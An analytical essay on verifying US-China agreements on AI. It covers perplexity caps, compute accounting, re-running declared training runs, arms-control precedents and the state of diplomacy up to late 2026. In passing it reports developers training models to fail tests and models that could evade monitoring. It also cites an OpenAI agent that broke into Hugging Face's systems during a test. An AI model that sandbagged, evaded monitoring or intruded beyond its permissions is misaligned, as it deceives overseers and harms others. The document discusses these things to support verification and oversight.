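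They would also have to keep raising that credit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores at a given perplexity rose 6.9 index points a year, while the best open models' scores rose 13.3. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because labs under a cap would probably put more effort into the second stage.

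Kaplan also objected that a cap on pretraining could push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk that models stop doing what people intend. The launcher freeze of 1972 similarly encouraged extra warheads. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

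Kaplan also objected that a lab could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this, but if a lab changed its training objective or how it splits text into tokens, it might be unclear whether that was cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

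Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and labs could then amend the rule. They worry more about research that labs would complete but not use. If a cap lifted or a lab broke it, these unused improvements could quickly restore most of the lost progress, and a thief could use them sooner. At present each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

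Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention on monitoring and on how much of the work AI does. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they aren't obviously easier to verify. A developer can train a finished model to fail a test, and there is no agreed way to measure how much research AI does. Loss, however, lets developers forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning begins, so it would be useful to include in a declaration, though it would be a poor limit on its own.

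### Ways to check a declaration

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm that chips are used as their owner declares and that there are no large undeclared uses. They describe six "layers" of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect violations by itself, so the others could still work if one failed. The table lists these layers alongside the inspections and tests that Scher and Thiergart describe.

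| Check | What it shows | What can stay confidential | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Number, type and location | Models, data and code | Inspectors and cameras | Access, and a complete first list |
| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip ran | The contents of both | Early commercial versions | Chips that can resist a state's engineers |
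| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | The traffic, if a trusted device analyses it | Possibly suitable devices | Vetted taps and analysis software |
| Sensors and re-running | Whether declared work accounts for a site's total | Data and weights, inside a trusted cluster | Basic power meters | Trusted clusters, sealed enclosures, tests for faked records |
| Tests in a secure facility | A declared model's scores | Weights and test questions | Protected computing on some Nvidia chips | Stronger security and better tests |
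| Whistleblowers and interviews | False records, hidden sites | Anything outside the agreed questions | Precedents in other fields | Protection for staff from their own government |
| National intelligence | Possibly any violation | Whatever the agencies fail to collect | Intelligence agencies | A way to convince third parties |

Chip counting could begin soonest. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Newer chips could instead be located by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This works only if each chip has a secret key that nobody can extract, because anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else.

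Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting to check what the chips are doing. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the owner shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 90 percent of them, about 1.4 million remain, fewer than the 3.5 million needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations. But three such months would leave 4.3 million unverified, so inspectors would also have to check that nobody had spread one run over several months.

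### A declared run from notice to confirmation

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and a company in one of them wants to train a model at a site with 20,000 H100s. Inspectors have already counted the chips. Thirty days before training starts, the company gives notice that 16,000 chips will train the model for 60 days while the other 4,000 serve users. This comes to 23 million chip-hours of training, or about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

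The company also registers a hash of its training code and data. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file is altered, but it doesn't reveal the file's contents. During the run, the company saves a snapshot of the weights every hour and immediately registers its hash. By the end, it has registered 1,440 snapshots and can't alter any of them without the change being detectable. Power meters and network taps also record whether the site is about as busy as it should be.

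Inspectors then pick 20 of those hours at random. For each hour, the company takes the starting snapshot, code and data to a small cluster in a building that both states have searched and jointly guard. The cluster repeats the hour's training and compares the result with the next registered snapshot. With 500 chips, one hour of the original run takes 32 hours to repeat, and all 20 take about 27 days. The inspectors learn whether the results match but never see the weights.

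A small sample can be enough because a useful violation would be large. To free 3.5 million chip-hours for a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, the company would have to falsify about 15 percent of its hourly records. If a re-run always exposes a false record, inspectors who checked twenty records at random would catch at least one false one about 96 percent of the time. But two honest runs can differ slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors must therefore allow some difference, and a company could try to hide cheating within it. Baker and colleagues list how to test for code and data designed to fool a re-run as an unsolved problem.

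The company could also declare real work but exaggerate how many chips it needs. If 12,000 would have been enough, the other 4,000 could secretly do something else for 60 days, a total of 5.8 million chip-hours. A re-run would expose this by taking 24 hours instead of 32, unless the company had deliberately written slow code. Inspectors therefore need an independent estimate of how fast the work should go.

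The 4,000 chips that answer users could also carry out a secret training run. Inspectors could guard against this by restricting the cables between the chips, rather than checking every conversation. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry text to users, but they would hinder training a large model across groups, because the chips would have to constantly exchange large updates. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

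When training ends, inspectors check that the hash of the finished model matches the registered one, then test the model in a secure facility whose chips run only programs that both sides have approved. The developer can't see the test questions in advance, and the inspectors receive the scores but not the weights. They could also measure the model's loss on newly written text that neither side chose alone.

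The inspectors could then confirm that the run was about the size declared, that too little chip time remained for another large one, and that the model achieved certain scores. They would be confirming this only for the version they tested. The company might improve its model a good deal afterwards, since o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. It could also run more copies than it had declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre, but that would not help once someone had taken a copy out.

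### Doubts about whether it would work

McCandlish's disclosure about Claude revived the concern that monitoring large clusters may miss leading models if developers can train them with relatively little computation. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous soon or may be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had referred to most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest ones could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

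Nesov's correction helps for now, but the trend is still a problem for verification. Baker and colleagues cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, but a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only two weeks on 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that better algorithms and training spread over many sites are among the main difficulties, and that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. That would cost more and expose far more ordinary business to inspectors.

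The two sides may also be unable to trust the equipment. A Chinese official has good reason to suspect that an American chip will report whatever the US government wants, and an American official would suspect the same of a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues propose attaching separate devices, which both sides could examine, to existing chips. But they admit that until much more research is done, a state could probably evade the verification layers that rely on technology. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but say that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments that really wanted an agreement could start with inspectors and cameras.

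Whistleblower programmes and interviews are attractive because they need no new equipment, but how well they would work is uncertain, especially in a state that punishes disclosure and can choose loyal staff for a secret project. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite employing many people, and a secret AI project might need far fewer.

Verification can also do harm. Inspectors could steal models, and a device that can switch off a rival's chips to enforce an agreement could also be used to attack. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also distinguish verifying a rule from choosing a good one. Even if inspectors correctly confirmed that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations, or that a model's loss stayed above 0.89, the model might still be dangerous.

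## On what terms rivals might accept observation of AI

In early 1963 Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Washington and Beijing would have to make similar judgements about AI, even if all the monitoring equipment worked.

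### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties of a technology to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Having civilian uses can't alone explain the difference, because almost every military technology has them. The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspectors more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

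Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

| Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits, with several kinds of monitoring |
| No | No | 6, including nuclear technology | Some limits, often with intrusive inspection |
| Yes | Yes | 16, including warships | Many limits, with restricted inspection or none |
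| No | Yes | 5, including drones and cyber weapons | No limits except a ban on biological weapons that was very hard to verify |

A technology can move from one row to another. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and ICBMs used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site before agreeing to a missile freeze, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, ICBMs were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the SALT agreements possible and better satellites had little to do with it. Coe and Vaynman credited the satellites. Both probably mattered, since satellites could help only if ICBMs and space rockets were visibly different.

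Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last row, which they call the "dead zone". Military and civilian AI can use the same chips and much the same training, and any sign of a system's purpose may be hidden in its code. A developer could adapt a civilian model for military work without changing anything a satellite could see. AI is also spreading through both armies and economies, so an inspector examining one system might learn about many others.

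This is a strong argument against an agreement that limits only military AI. It is weaker against one that requires states to declare every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from answering users, which is hard but may be possible, rather than military from civilian use. Wide use would still be a problem, since a data centre might serve both a bank and an intelligence agency. But under such an agreement AI would be closer to warships, which states did manage to limit.

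Vaynman and Volpe's data also do not test AI directly. They left out technologies that are only components of weapons or only improve them, such as microprocessors, and much military AI would belong to that group. They say that including these technologies would have seemed to support their theory, because no agreements limit them, but that states had little to gain from limits anyway.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose capability in which states compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed to count and cap such things. That may be right about caps, but observation without caps is a more modest aim, and chips and electricity are among the easiest parts of an AI programme to observe.

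### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, a joint secretariat would compare them with an inventory of chips, and inspectors could request access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

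Daley argues that three familiar problems would make each other worse. Evidence that reassures one side exposes the other's secrets, limiting that exposure leaves doubt, and better analysis reveals more secrets as well as more violations.

Suppose a country's data centres report to a rival every week how many of their chips were in use. The reports help show whether the declared training accounts for all the chips' work. They may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is, especially to an analyst who has satellite pictures and hiring records. The inspected country therefore insists on monthly totals. These make it easier to hide a training run, so the rival becomes more suspicious. AI can help the rival's analysts learn more from the monthly totals, including more secrets, and future software might extract still more from stored records. The inspected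 country has to allow for this, so it offers even less data.

Opponents at home can then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspection. Daley's example is muffling an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology and on whether anyone would notice the digging. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, and supporters stressed how hard it would be. Scientists could narrow the disagreement but not decide how much risk was acceptable.

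The cycle isn't inevitable, because a government that demands access usually has to grant it too. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the prospect of Soviet officers in American factories led Washington to ask for less access. An American official who wanted to search any Chinese data centre would likewise have to consider the prospect of Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow tasks. Safeguards on the equipment also cannot limit what spies learn elsewhere.

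He also wants experts from both countries to test monitoring methods before their governments settle their positions. Seismologists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. Monitoring would also have to be fast, because a forbidden training run can't be stopped once someone has trained and copied the model.

### Whether a leader would join

Daley's proposal assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. He argues that if a large enough lead in AI would give a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept monitoring, although the side that is behind might welcome it.

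A simple calculation shows when this is true. Let G be the value of a lasting advantage to the leader, q the amount by which being observed would reduce its chance of getting one, and W the value of what it would learn about its rival. The leader gains from joining if

W > q × G

Suppose G is 100 and W is 5. A leader whose chance of winning would fall from 90 to 87 percent should join, because it would lose 3 and gain 5. A leader whose chance would fall from 40 to 30 percent should refuse, because it would lose 10. The choice depends on how much the leader's advantage relies on secrecy, so a leader that would win anyway can accept being watched. Daley is right if the laggard could use a warning to catch up, steal the model or threaten an attack.

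The leader may also fear an accident in the laggard's programme. If a badly controlled Chinese system could harm Americans, Washington would have a reason to want information about that system however large the American lead was, and this makes W larger.

Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies offer fits Daley's condition, since the United States was ahead but expected its lead to be short. The Soviet Union, which was behind, refused, partly to hide its weakness. Daley says less about this problem, but China might similarly prefer that nobody could count its best chips exactly.

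American officials now talk as if they want to keep their lead in AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and says China is probably many years behind in chips. CAISI's tests of published models found a gap of about eight months. An official who thinks mainly about chips may therefore expect the lead to last longer than the tests suggest, and see less reason to accept observation.

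### Watching and taking

Moscow tolerated American satellites partly because they could photograph a missile without taking it. A spy who copies an AI model's weights takes the capability itself and can use it immediately. The victim loses much of its lead and may become less secure, since the thief can search the model for weaknesses. No government is likely to accept such copying as a way to check compliance.

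Rivals would find even a quieter intrusion hard to tolerate. An American hacker in a Chinese data centre might want only the list of training jobs, but Chinese engineers who detected him couldn't know whether he was about to copy the weights or sabotage the chips. A satellite passing overhead poses no such threat. Soviet negotiators made a similar distinction in 1970 between national technical means and espionage.

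Some cases are less clear. Testing a published model seems acceptable because its developer chose to release it. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, requires no break-in but transfers some capability. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 intensified an argument in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards.

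### The satellite clause in a draft AI treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

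Article X of the draft borrows the ABM Treaty's clauses on non-interference and concealment almost unchanged and, like the 1972 text, doesn't define interference. Its commentary counts satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other remote sensing as national technical means, but the clause leaves open whether breaking into a computer network counts. A government could claim that its hackers were verifying the treaty and that anyone who shut them out was interfering.

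The AI draft omits the 1972 exemption for current construction practices. This closes a loophole, but companies encrypt their network traffic and put their equipment indoors for ordinary reasons, so a complaint would have to show that they were doing so deliberately to impede verification. A list of permitted security practices, agreed in advance, would probably work better than either version.

Other parts of Article X might make the clause harder to accept. The treaty's technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing everything it received, unfiltered, including monitoring data and inspection results. This would help each government reach its own conclusions, but it is nearly the opposite of what Daley recommends. Under Article X, inspectors are to protect sensitive information, and another article allows less physical access at sensitive sites, but neither provision prevents the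 two governments from studying the data they do receive.

Inspections of suspicious sites would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The draft also allows parties, as a last resort, to sabotage a forbidden AI project or seize its chips. An accurate register of chips would help them do either, so Khrushchev's complaint about photographs of missile bases would also apply to the register.

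### When companies hold the information

Cold War governments owned the missiles they declared. Private companies now own many of the most important chips and models, so a government would first have to find out from them what it had to declare. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialised safety groups have much of the knowledge about AI risks, while governments have the authority to make policy and handle a crisis.

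Governments can inspect private businesses. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. Foreign inspection is harder to arrange. During negotiations over the 1993 chemical weapons ban, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to protect, both from domestic competitors and from a foreign state.

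Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that American officials work closely with AI developers so that talks with China do not accidentally reveal commercial or security secrets. It also warns officials to keep the companies' interests in mind. This matters because a company that helps decide what is too sensitive to discuss can also keep its failures off the agenda.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI laboratories can alter global security before governments can write rules. The parties to New START updated their shared database every six months, which would be too infrequent for a training run that takes two weeks.

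OpenAI and Anthropic have already published some figures that governments might want in a declaration, but companies can stop voluntary disclosure whenever it becomes inconvenient. The Center for American Progress, a research organisation, also thinks key groups may not take up proposals to slow AI development until Washington or Beijing shows interest.

### Where diplomacy stands

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted to manage specific security risks. According to Brookings, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision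 to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, they also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official Chinese list of results, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers this in three sentences, one of which schedules the next exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

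Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They are meant to make each side more transparent to the other, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Bessent described the aim similarly before the summit, as more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The measures don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

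An incident channel could still correct some false beliefs. Xiao cites the OpenAI agent that, during a test, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such an agent attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for an American operation, and a quick explanation could help. But when the commission of the 1970s discussed a suspicious silo, both sides could check the answer with satellites, whereas an AI incident may leave evidence that only the developer can see.

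In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, like the consultations the two countries' militaries hold on safety at sea. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will create "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can test models and follow up.

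#### Chinese views

Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese experts have made more specific proposals. In China Daily (2026), Teng recommends emergency channels for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems and compares these channels to Cold War crisis management. Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and let them develop into something more formal.

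Xiao criticises Washington for expanding sanctions and export controls while wanting to discuss shared risks, and Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the dialogue. She asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before they meet. None of these proposals would let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres.

Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. If the same data centres served the party's internal security, inspectors could face a problem like the one at Saddam Hussein's palaces.

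#### Shenzhen and Manchester

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

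Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour in this way when limits on a technology cannot be verified. They accept that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. But they mean behaviour whose effects others can observe, and a missile launched by a machine looks the same as one launched by an officer. The Shenzhen understanding may shape how the two armed forces write their own rules, but neither could easily detect a violation by the other.

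On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office, says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would go furthest beyond what Washington and Beijing have agreed, particularly if they applied to governments as well as companies. They are also likely to be the hardest part to negotiate, since Trump had spoken against regulation eleven days before Burnham's proposal.
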